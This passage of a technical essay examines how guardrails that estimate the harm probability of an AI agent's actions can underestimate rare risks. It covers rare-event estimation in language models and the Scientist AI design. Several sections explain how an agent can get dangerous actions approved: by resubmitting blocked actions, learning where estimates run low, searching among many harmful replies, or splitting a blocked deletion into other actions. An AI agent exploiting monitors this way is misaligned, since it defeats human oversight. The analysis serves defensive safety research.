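A more realistic prior might carry the weight of about 10,000 earlier trials and have an average harm probability of 0.0001. After 500 clean simulations, the average falls only to about 0.000095. A guardrail could approve the action at that average, but the approval would depend almost entirely on the prior. If the developer based the prior on deletions of unused databases, the prior would be wrong for this deletion.

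### The cost of certifying very small risks

Sampling is manageable at C = 0.0001 if each draw is quick. At a tenth of a second per draw, 30,000 draws take 50 minutes on one processor, and several processors can share the work. If an action could do a thousand times as much damage for the same benefit, C would be 0.0000001, and the same processor would need about 35 days.

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy in real time would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. They would still wait 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

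Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the bugs found in six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take at least 45,000 years of testing per program. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so testing becomes less productive over time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, illustrate this with a command and control system whose average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

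Simulation can run faster than real life, which gives a guardrail one advantage over these engineers. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day could be tested to their standard in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. However, Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. Reliability measured in one environment does not carry over to another, and they knew of no way to convert one measurement into the other.

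### Why the rule of three fails for unreachable regions

The rule of three has the same requirement, because its upper limit applies to the distribution that the sampler draws from. A sampler that cannot produce B will never draw it, whatever B's posterior probability is, so B's absence from the draws is no evidence against it. After a million draws without B, the rule would give an upper limit of 0.000003, but the exact harm probability is 300 times as high.

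The draws also have to be independent. A sampler that changes one detail of a theory at a time produces long runs of nearly identical theories, so 30,000 draws may be equivalent to only 300 independent ones. That raises the upper limit from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent. Tests for independence cannot detect that a sampler has never left the neighbourhood of A, because they compare the draws with one another and not with theories elsewhere.

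### When the estimate is too high

Approximation does not always underestimate risk. The deletion example is skewed because one improbable theory accounts for almost all the risk. If every theory gave a harm probability of about 0.0009, a single draw would give an accurate estimate. If the improbable theory were the safe one, missing it would make the estimate slightly too high. Even in the deletion example, 39 per cent of runs overestimate the risk.

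A sampler that focuses on dangerous outcomes will overestimate the risk unless someone corrects the weights. If a developer tells the Explainer to focus on what could go wrong, and half of its draws are B, the unweighted average would be 0.45, which is 500 times too high.

Mistakes in recognising harm can also inflate the estimate. Suppose a language model judges whether each simulated outcome is harmful and wrongly labels one in 5,000 harmless outcomes as harmful. Every harmless action would then have an estimated harm probability of about 0.0002, and the guardrail would reject them all. Even very low error rates matter here because, as in *The First Positive*, false alarms outnumber real cases when real cases are rare enough.

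Finally, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining upper limits from the rule of three makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5 per cent level. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the sampler finds no harm in 500 independent simulations of each. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.6 per cent for each step, and the ten limits add up to 6 per cent. But the chance that all 5,000 simulations are clean depends only on the sum of the ten harm probabilities, and it falls to 5 per cent when that sum is 0.6 per cent. The correct limit for the whole plan is 0.6 per cent, a tenth of the figure from adding the limits.

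## How far estimates of rare language model failures miss in practice

Researchers can test whether sampling understates rare risks by running a small language model billions of times, counting how often a rare output appears, and comparing the result with an estimate from a far smaller sample. In these tests, when methods that have to find examples of a failure are far off, their estimates tend to be too low, and some methods return zero. One method that constructs artificial examples errs by overestimating instead.

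### Estimates checked against billions of samples

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. In their 2024 paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton asked how often one particular token would get the highest score on random inputs. To find the true answer, they ran 2^32 inputs, or about 4.3 billion, from each of eight distributions.

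*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reused these counts to compare four methods. Parulekar and Liu chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and tested models with one, two and four layers. The counts are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10^−7 comes up about 430 times in 4.3 billion runs, with a standard error of about 5 per cent. One with a probability of 10^−9 comes up about four times, with a standard error of 48 per cent.

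Two of the methods applied importance sampling to the input. They searched for token sequences that trigger the target token, then reweighted those sequences. For the rarest tokens, they often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, as a sampler does when it misses a failure region.

The other two methods work with activations, the numbers inside the network just before it scores the next token, instead of searching through text. Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand recorded activations yield a million combinations, so nearly always some combinations produce the target. But QLD treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be in a real model. Its estimates are too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

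Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, uses splitting. It starts with 2,000 activations and keeps the 40 per cent that come closest to producing the target token. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy below that round's cutoff. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so after 23 rounds it is about 0.4^23, or 7 × 10^−10.

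GA-AMLS gave the most accurate estimates overall, but some were more than a thousand times too low. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to the distribution they had assumed for the activations. They tried several distributions on 12 tokens from the hardest set of inputs. With a bell curve, which makes extreme activations very improbable, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. That number fell to one with their default distribution, which has heavier tails, and to zero with still heavier tails.

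Without the true counts, these errors would have been hard to notice. Five independent runs on the same token usually agreed to within about 25 per cent, even when all five were far too low. The standard checks on the sampler's movement also looked normal in the runs with the largest underestimates.

### Scoring an estimate of a rare probability

QLD is too high and GA-AMLS is occasionally far too low, so choosing between them depends on which error is worse. Parulekar and Liu propose a score, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, that makes this choice explicit. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

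B(q | p) = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at each point from q to p, giving more weight to small probabilities. A larger α increases that weight, so underestimates are penalized more. The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Multiplying the result by q^(α − 2) makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the true probability is 10^−5 or 10^−9.

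The cost of a tenfold error is easy to work out if ε is small enough to ignore. Substituting t = qu removes q from the weighted loss and leaves

overestimate: ∫ (u − 1) × u^(−α) du, from 1 to 10

underestimate: ∫ (1 − u) × u^(−α) du, from 0.1 to 1

With α = 2, the loss is about 1.4 for the overestimate (ln 10 + 0.1 − 1) and about 6.7 for the underestimate (10 − 1 − ln 10).

| α | Cost of a tenfold underestimate | Cost of a tenfold overestimate | Ratio |
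|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.405 | 40.5 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 6.70 | 1.40 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 | 100 |

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero. They avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real deployment.

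Which method has the lower average loss depends on α. At α = 1.5, the average loss on the one-layer model was 17 for GA-AMLS and 67 for QLD. Being wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token would give a loss of 17, and a factor of about 1,300 would give 67, although a few very bad estimates raise both averages. At α = 2 the order reversed, with 670 for GA-AMLS and 7.9 for QLD. At this α, a thousandfold overestimate gives a loss of 5.9, less than a tenfold underestimate, while a thousandfold underestimate gives 992. The importance samplers did much worse than both methods, with average losses above 80,000, because a single estimate of zero for a token with a probability of 10^−7 gives a loss of about 300,000.

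GA-AMLS's lead at α = 1.5 is less secure than these averages suggest. GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tied on the two-layer model, and when Parulekar and Liu excluded the tokens with the least reliable counts, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD in every comparison.

An error changes a guardrail's decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold C, so no single α describes the guardrail's losses. With C at 0.0001, a tenfold underestimate of a 0.00001 risk doesn't change the decision, and neither does a tenfold overestimate of a 0.0009 risk. The loss function is more useful for choosing an estimator than for predicting the damage that estimator will do.

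For stress tests of the rarest events, Parulekar and Liu suggest giving more weight to small values of q, for instance by a factor of 1/q with α = 2. This setting could reward underestimates. Suppose the evidence leaves 10^−5 and 10^−9 as equally likely values of q. Their average is 5 × 10^−6, but the estimate with the lowest expected loss is about 2 × 10^−9. Parulekar and Liu's argument that honest estimates score best applies when q is known, which is not the case here.

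Squared error is an even worse measure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that relative squared error, (p/q − 1)² for an estimate p of a true probability q, never exceeds 1 for an underestimate but reaches 81 for a tenfold overestimate. A program that always printed zero would therefore score 1. For an event with a probability of 10^−9, ordinary sampling with 128 draws has an expected score of about 7.8 million, so the program would look millions of times better. Similarly, in their own data, the rarest event had the worst estimates, most of them too low, but the largest apparent improvement over ordinary sampling.

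They instead score each estimate by how many factors of ten separate p and q, and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error. For each event, they report the error that 95 per cent of repeated estimates stay within.

### Reweighting rare outputs

Yang and colleagues also change the source of the randomness. They fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces a rare output. In most of their tests, the rare output is one in which a specified token appears within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens.

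At each step, the model assigns a probability to the chosen token, whether or not it then produces that token. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives a number whose average over many runs is exactly the probability of this event. Because every run contributes to the estimate, about a million runs were enough to estimate a probability of 4 × 10^−9 to within 0.74 per cent. Counting occurrences would take about 100 billion runs to estimate a probability of 10^−9 to within 10 per cent.

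The method under test does not use this shortcut, because most failures have no such formula. It uses importance sampling, with a second distribution in which the event is common. Each text that contains the event counts as

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the second distribution

Outputs without a failure count as zero, and the estimate is the average over all draws. Suppose the original model produces a failure once in 10,000 outputs and the second distribution produces one in 20 per cent of outputs. In 500 draws from the second distribution, there will be about 100 failures with an average weight of 0.0005. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's failure rate. Ordinary sampling from the original model would have a 95 per cent chance of finding no failure in 500 draws.

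The estimate is reliable only if the second distribution covers the different ways of failing in roughly the right proportions. Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts:

relative variance = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

N is the number of draws, r is the share of them that contain the event, and D measures how unevenly the second distribution covers the ways the event can happen. If 30 per cent of draws contained the event and coverage were perfect, 128 draws would give a typical error of about 14 per cent. In practice, for 60 events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7 on the model GPT-2 Small, the average 95 per cent error was a factor of about 15. Uneven coverage must account for most of the difference.

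The method looks for a suitable distribution in rounds, making the event more common while penalising departures from the original model. If the penalty is too weak, the distribution concentrates on a few ways of producing the event, and the estimates fall far below the true probability. The method adjusts the penalty by checking how much the weights vary, but this check cannot detect ways of producing the event that never came up.

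They also tested a sampler from Dorman and colleagues, which repeatedly rewrites the end of a text and favours versions closer to the target. The table compares one estimate from each method with the reference probability for five tokens.

| Reference probability | Iterative method | Rewriting sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10^−4 | 6.2 × 10^−4 | 6.0 × 10^−4 |
| 1.1 × 10^−5 | 7.5 × 10^−6 | 7.4 × 10^−6 |
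| 1.8 × 10^−6 | 2.4 × 10^−6 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10^−7 | 9.4 × 10^−8 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10^−8 | 1.3 × 10^−8 | 0 |

All five of the iterative method's estimates were within about 36 per cent of the reference, three too low and two too high. The rewriting sampler was about as accurate for the two most common tokens but never found the other three. The usual test of whether its separate runs agreed would not necessarily have revealed this failure, since runs that all miss the event agree perfectly. The comparison may somewhat understate the rewriting sampler's accuracy, because Yang and colleagues did not tune it for each token, though they gave it more computing time than they gave their own method.

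Events that can happen in more ways are harder to estimate, and real failures seldom have to follow one fixed order. When three given words had to appear in a fixed order, the iterative method needed 1,152 draws to get 95 per cent of its estimates within a factor of ten. It needed 4,096 when the words could appear in any order, even though that event was three times as common.

Preparing the second distribution also takes time. For events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7 in texts of 50 tokens, an estimate within a factor of ten took about 37 minutes on one processor, compared with about 25 days for ordinary sampling. The speedup helps someone auditing a model before release, but 37 minutes per action is too slow for a guardrail.

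### Harmful answers from chat models

Producing a chosen word is a stand-in for a real failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often chat models give harmful answers, as scored by another language model. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when they answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them and Qwen to 64 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 per cent. A test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all of these risks.

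Angell and colleagues then used reweighting to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request. They matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^−4.

At that level, however, the reference is weak. If a request has a harm probability of 0.0001, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, and none 37 per cent of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference was zero. A request with a probability of 0.00001 therefore had about a 10 per cent chance of being included, and its reference would then be at least ten times too high. So the comparison cannot show whether estimates below 0.0001 tend to be too high or too low. The requests they left out could still have harm probabilities of up to 0.0003 by the rule of three, which is three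 times the C of the deletion example.

The comparison also cannot reveal scoring errors. The same model scored the answers behind both the estimate and the reference, so if it misses some kind of harm, both figures will be too low and will still agree.

The probability of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how a request is worded. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the rewordings were not meant to get round the refusals. For a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10^−7. For the most dangerous rewording it was 0.19, about 200,000 times as high. Even an accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be far too low when the next user words the same request differently.

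### From a small test to a whole deployment

Developers usually want to know the risk from requests that users will send later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measure the risk of each request in a small test set, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the worst risk among a much larger number of requests.

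If F is the share of requests whose harm probability is no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n independent requests exceeds that level is

1 − F^n

This is the formula for the probability of at least one harm over many approvals, with F in place of 1 − p. For the highest levels, the test set is too small to measure F directly, so the method fits a curve to the highest observed risks and extends it.

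Extrapolating from the fitted curve works if future requests are more extreme versions of those in the test, but it can fail if some are dangerous for a different reason. If a phrase occurs in one request in a million and always causes harm, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, so the fitted curve will almost certainly not reflect it. But a deployment with a million requests has a 63 per cent chance of including it at least once.

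The forecast also depends on the risk measured for each request. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that sampling enough answers took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead. Any request has many possible harmful answers, so the probability of one understates the total probability of a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues repeated the exercise with their own estimates of the total. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30 per cent of them to predict the worst risks among the other 70 per cent. The predictions were close, but the test was easy. The second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and because each original request had 25 rewordings, nearly every request in the second group had the same original as one in the first.

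### What a guardrail would have to do without

Reweighting works well on language models partly because a model gives the exact probability of any text it could produce. A guardrail that samples theories doesn't have the exact posterior probability of each theory, because that depends on a sum over all theories, including those nobody has thought of.

The researchers also knew which failure they were looking for. Yang and colleagues tried relaxing this condition by preparing a second distribution for the word "connect" and using it for events that other words could also satisfy. The error grew as they added alternative words. A guardrail could have the same trouble with the database if its search concentrated on broken reports when the real danger was to billing.

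The researchers could check their estimates only because they chose failures and models that made checking practical. The models with reference probabilities down to 10^−9 had at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and Parulekar and Liu used models with no more than four layers. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on harmful behaviour. Setting an upper limit for a guardrail would require another kind of method.

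The largest gap is between an output and its consequences. In the deletion example, the agent might issue the delete command every time, and an estimator could confirm that output probability of 1 with a handful of samples. But whether the command does harm depends on whether a billing system still reads from the database, and running the agent more times would not reveal that.

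## How an agent's choice of actions exploits underestimates

An agent chooses which actions to propose, and the guardrail approves or blocks them. Both choices favour actions with low estimated harm. An estimate can be low because the action is safe or because the estimate is wrong, so the guardrail has underestimated the harm of any dangerous action it approves.

### Accurate on average, wrong on approvals

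If the guardrail draws 500 theories for each proposal, its estimates for deletions like the one in the example are correct on average. But it approves only the 61 per cent for which it never drew theory B, and it underestimates the harm probability for all of these. The overestimates that offset these underestimates are all for deletions it rejects, for which the average estimate is about 0.0023.

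Bayes' rule gives the share of approved actions that are dangerous. Let π be the share of proposals whose exact harm probability is above the threshold C, f the chance that the guardrail approves such a proposal, and s the chance that it approves a safe one. Then

dangerous share of approvals = πf / (πf + (1 − π)s)

If 1 per cent of proposals are like the deletion and the guardrail approves nearly all the safe ones, about 0.6 per cent of approvals are dangerous. The guardrail judges 99.4 per cent of proposals correctly, yet it stops only two in five of the dangerous ones. If half the proposals are like the deletion, 38 per cent of approvals are dangerous, although the guardrail has not changed. A developer can measure f and s before deployment, but π depends on the agent.

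In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap when they tested seven language models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. On recorded runs, a model could have good overall accuracy but detect risky actions poorly, because most of the recorded actions were safe.

In a similar case from the oracle paper's experiments, one guardrail took the highest harm probability from a set of plausible theories. When that set was small, its estimates were too high more often than guaranteed. But Bengio and colleagues found that these overestimates came from less dangerous actions, and that the estimates were usually too low for actions whose true harm probability was one half.

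### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because the highest estimate is likely to be an overestimate.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which every option has a true value of zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30.

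For a guardrail, the direction is reversed, because the agent benefits from the lowest estimate of harm. Suppose an agent can carry out a task in 30 ways, each with a true harm probability of 0.0009, and the estimates vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A single estimate then has about a 3 per cent chance of falling below C, which is 0.0001. The lowest of the 30 estimates is typically about 0.00009, and there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one is below C, even though the true probability is 0.0009 for every option.

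*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) considers a series of choices between two options. Picking the better-looking option each time may be the right policy, but adding up the estimates for the chosen options overstates the policy's value. A guardrail with a risk budget similarly underestimates its total risk, because it adds up only the estimates that were low enough to pass.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior. The prior is needed because a decision-maker has to know the average true value among actions with the same estimate, whereas an unbiased estimate is only correct on average for a given true value. If 1 per cent of proposals are like the deletion, an action with 500 clean draws has an average harm probability of about 0.0000065, so the guardrail can approve it. If more than about 17 per cent are like the deletion, the average is above C, and the guardrail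 should reject every action whose only evidence of safety is 500 clean draws. The correction therefore depends on π. If the agent raises π from 1 per cent to 50 per cent while the guardrail keeps its old prior, the corrected estimate is about 50 times too low.

An exact posterior predictive harm probability would not be subject to the curse if the prior were right and the agent knew no more than the guardrail. It would already equal the average true harm probability given the evidence, so choosing the action with the lowest estimate would not make that estimate too low. But an agent may have seen a configuration file that the guardrail has not, and may choose its action based on what it found there.

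### Why a second opinion may not help

One way to check each approval is to draw a second, independent sample. If the first 500 draws missed B by bad luck, another 500 would include it 39 per cent of the time. But if the sampler cannot produce B, the second sample will miss it too.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this kind of agreement can mislead. They study analysts who use a predictive model to find a better policy and then use a model to estimate how much better it is. A common safeguard is to split the data and train one model to choose the policy and another to evaluate it. They prove that even with this safeguard and accurate, stable and well-calibrated models, the estimated gain can still be far too high.

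Bastani and colleagues' main test simulates the assignment of refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment can produce higher employment than random assignment. The standard method nevertheless estimated a gain of around 60 per cent. They also searched a decade of papers in the journal *Management Science* and found 55 that reported gains from such policies. All but two of these papers used a model to evaluate the policies.

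Splitting the data removes errors due to chance, but both models can share a bias. Bastani and colleagues give the example of regularization, which stops a model from fitting noise by pulling its predictions towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting error may be small on past decisions and large on the unusual ones that an optimized policy selects. Similarly, a harm predictor trained mostly on harmless actions could tend to predict little harm for unfamiliar actions, and an agent that searches widely will propose more of them.

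### Submitting the same action again

An agent does not need a clever strategy to benefit from chance errors. Coding agents often retry a command that fails, and if each submission triggers a fresh sample, every retry is another chance for the sampler to miss B. When a single sample misses B with probability f, the chance of approval within k submissions is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With 500 draws, f is about 0.61, so the deletion has a 94 per cent chance of approval by the third attempt.

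| Submissions | 500 draws each | 3,000 draws each | 9,000 draws each | Sampler cannot reach B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 5% | 0.01% | 100% |
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 0.04% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 40% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 99% | 1.2% | 100% |

A sample of 3,000 draws looks adequate for one decision, but an agent that tries a hundred times has a 99 per cent chance of approval. Tripling the sample to 9,000 draws reduces that chance to about 1 per cent. Larger samples are therefore a good defence against blind repetition, as long as the sampler can reach B.

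Zhao and colleagues tested guardrails in a loop where the agent revised blocked actions and resubmitted them. In office-style digital tasks, the guardrail raised the safety scores of all four agents by between 3 and 10 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose by 13 percentage points for one agent and fell for the other three. Resubmission is only one possible reason for the declines, since the guardrail's predictions were also unreliable. The loop also used about six times as many tokens as an unguarded agent in the digital tasks.

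### Ways to stop resubmission

If the guardrail reused the same 500 draws whenever the agent submitted the deletion, the chance of a false approval would stay at 61 per cent however often the agent tried. But if the guardrail uses one fixed set of draws for every action, the agent can look for an action that happens to do well on that set. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the resulting bias: when a decision-maker picks the option with the lowest average loss in a sample, that average is, in expectation, no higher than the option's real loss and typically lower. Suppose the agent has ten dangerous actions available, each harmful under a different theory with a posterior of 0.001. A fixed set of 500 draws will miss about six of the ten theories on average and will almost never include them all.

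The guardrail could also keep the highest estimate it has ever produced for an action. A rejection would then be permanent, which again leaves the chance of a false approval at 61 per cent. But safe actions could be blocked by bad luck. If B's posterior were 0.00001, the deletion would be safe enough to approve, but after a hundred submissions there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one sample had included B and blocked the deletion for good.

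Pooling the draws from all submissions works better, because each retry then adds 500 draws to the same estimate and makes it more accurate. If the first sample includes B once, the pooled estimate stays above C until the total passes about 9,000 draws, and by then the sampler will almost certainly have drawn B again. The chance that the guardrail first rejects the deletion and later approves it is less than 1 in 20,000. But pooling doesn't help in the 61 per cent of cases where the first sample misses B, because the guardrail then approves the deletion on the first submission.

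A developer could also limit the number of attempts. With a limit of three submissions, the guardrail needs about 4,100 draws per submission to keep the overall chance of approval to 5 per cent, compared with 3,000 for a single attempt. The guardrail can treat repeated attempts as evidence too. In the Scientist AI design, the context for a harm prediction can include earlier queries, so the Predictor could give a higher harm probability to an action that the agent has already submitted nine times.

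All these measures depend on the guardrail recognising when two proposals amount to the same action. An agent that cannot delete the database might instead drop its tables one at a time or set its retention period to zero days. If the guardrail treats these as new actions, the count starts again, but if it groups actions too broadly, one rejected deletion could block many harmless actions.

### An agent that learns where the estimates are low

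Blindly resubmitting a blocked action works only if the guardrail's estimate changes between attempts. An agent that has learned for which kinds of action the guardrail underestimates the probability of harm can get a dangerous action approved the first time, even if the guardrail always gives the same estimate for the same action. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open in the oracle paper and note that neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them.

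An agent can learn to exploit underestimates without intending to. Suppose developers train it with the guardrail in place and reward it for finishing tasks. It receives b for a safe method, 2b for a dangerous shortcut that the guardrail approves, and nothing for a blocked action. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of a method by its average reward, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. If the guardrail always misses the danger and approves the shortcut, the shortcut grows from 1 per cent of proposals to 56 per cent in seven rounds. If the guardrail approves it 61 per cent of the time, the shortcut spreads more slowly, but it still spreads because its average reward is 1.2b. To remove the incentive, the guardrail would have to block the shortcut at least half the time, or the developers would have to penalise blocked proposals.

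The incentive exists only if dangerous actions bring higher rewards than safe ones. Bengio and colleagues built this condition into the oracle paper's experiments. Their agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and a reward above a certain limit counted as an explosion that ended the run. The options with the highest expected rewards were therefore the most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a conflict between a user's profits and safety.

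Testing the guardrail on ordinary proposals would not reveal what the agent had learned. The agent would be proposing a different mix of actions, but the guardrail's estimates for ordinary proposals would be as accurate as before.

### LawZero's case against coordinated errors

The 2026 Scientist AI paper gives a three-premise argument that a guardrail's errors will rarely add up to serious harm.

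Bengio and colleagues consider harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause, such as a system escaping human oversight. Such a harm would require the Predictor to underestimate the danger repeatedly, across many queries or users, in ways that fit together. The harms they consider also include ones that require very large errors.

The second premise is that Predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare at every level of training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. Two Predictors with the same loss can make quite different errors, and most combinations of errors do not serve any one harmful plan. It would not be enough for dangerous Predictors to be rare overall, because training moves from high loss to low loss and could pass through a level where they are common.

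According to the third premise, training does not favour the dangerous Predictors, because it never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training could still make dangerous Predictors more common by accident, if they shared some feature that it does favour.

The theorem turns these premises into a bound. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. The authors divide Predictors into narrow bands of equal width according to their loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

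probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands is too. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

The theorem does not show that either factor is small, and the authors say neither can be computed directly in practice. Their illustrative figure for the mental-health chatbot, 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000, shows how small R_shell might be if errors were independent.

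They also propose testing their claim that R_shell is small by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

### One omission can cause many errors

The argument is strongest when each error has a separate cause, but a missed region can produce many errors from one cause. Suppose that in one training run out of a hundred, the Explainer never learns to propose the statement "another system reads from this database". A Predictor from that run could misjudge a thousand deletions for the same reason. The probability of making all thousand errors is then about 0.01, whereas it would be 0.01^1,000, or 10^−2,000, if the errors were independent.

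The theorem would still be true in this case, but its bound would be too weak to be reassuring. If a thousand wrong deletions amounted to the harm in question, these Predictors would count as dangerous, so C_bad × R_shell would have to be at least 0.01.

An appendix to the paper addresses shared causes indirectly, by defining the difficulty of a harm as the number of independent errors it requires. In the deletion example, that number could be close to one. According to the appendix, dangerous Predictors may also be much more common if the harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which a Predictor can change a great deal while its loss barely changes.

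Errors about rare events can be of this kind. If training uses the common logarithmic loss, reporting 0.000001 when the posterior is 0.0009 adds about 0.005 to the loss on that query. Reporting 0.5 for a statement that is certainly true adds 0.69, more than a hundred times as much. Training would therefore do far more to correct the second error, although the first gets a dangerous deletion approved. The Scientist AI design requires training to give questions about harm a minimum total weight, which should help. But that weight is shared among all kinds of harm questions, so questions about old databases may still get very little of it.

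Bengio and colleagues expect systematic misunderstandings to be rare because they would conflict with paraphrases and related statements, and training penalises such conflicts. An omission may cause fewer conflicts, since a statement the Explainer never proposes cannot contradict the statements it does propose.

A shared omission does not fit well under either the paper's main argument or its exclusion of honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The mistakes are honest because the Predictor has no hidden goal, but they occur together as if someone had coordinated them.

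### When an agent chooses the queries

The paper also doesn't cover adversarial queries or the safety of agentic systems built on the Predictor. LawZero repeats the second exclusion in its announcement, but its research director, Iulian Serban, calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems" in the same announcement. In that role, the Predictor would judge actions proposed by an agent that may have been rewarded in training for getting its actions approved.

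The chatbot example shows how much this matters. The figure of 10^−20,000 is the probability that a Predictor makes an error on each of 10,000 particular replies. An agent does not need those particular errors if it can choose among several harmful replies at every turn, because it only has to find one that the guardrail wrongly approves. If the chance of an error is still 0.01 for each reply, and errors are independent, the probability of finding one at all 10,000 turns is

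(1 − 0.99^m)^10,000

where m is the number of replies the agent can try at each turn.

| Harmful replies the agent can try per turn | Probability of an error at every turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−20,000 |
| 10 | About 10^−10,195 |
| 100 | About 10^−1,979 |
| 1,000 | 65% |

The Predictor is the same in every row, and its errors are individually random, with no tendency to fit together. However, an agent with 1,000 replies to choose from can select the ones whose errors happen to fit together.

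The Predictor in the Scientist AI design has no preference about the outcome that would lead it to help the agent, so the agent has to find the Predictor's errors by itself. The design also records an agent's text as something the agent said, which should make it harder to sway the Predictor with instructions or false assurances. Neither feature prevents the agent from choosing actions whose probability of harm the Predictor underestimates.

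Limiting attempts is a strong defence here if the agent has to search during deployment. Even a limit of 100 replies per turn makes success at every turn practically impossible. The search would also be easy to notice, because the guardrail would reject about 99 harmful replies for each one it approved. But an agent that had learned during training which replies pass would need only one attempt per turn, so it would not produce a run of rejections.

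## Rejecting an action when any plausible theory predicts harm

A pessimistic guardrail takes the highest harm probability that any plausible theory assigns to an action, and rejects the action if that probability is above the threshold C. A plausible theory that predicts disaster can therefore block the action, even if its posterior is so low that it would have little influence on an average over theories.

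Bengio and colleagues motivate the rule with the oracle paper's committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. Suppose the committee has 20 equally credible members. Nineteen put an action's probability of harm at zero, and one puts it at 0.001. The average is 0.00005, half of C, so an averaging guardrail approves the action. If the lone member is right, the true harm probability is ten times C. A committee that adopts its highest estimate cannot make this mistake, because that estimate is at least as high as the correct member's.

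For almost any action, someone could invent a theory that predicts disaster. The guardrail therefore has to exclude theories that the evidence has made too improbable, without excluding the true one. The oracle paper proves three bounds that do this under different conditions.

### A bound for independent data

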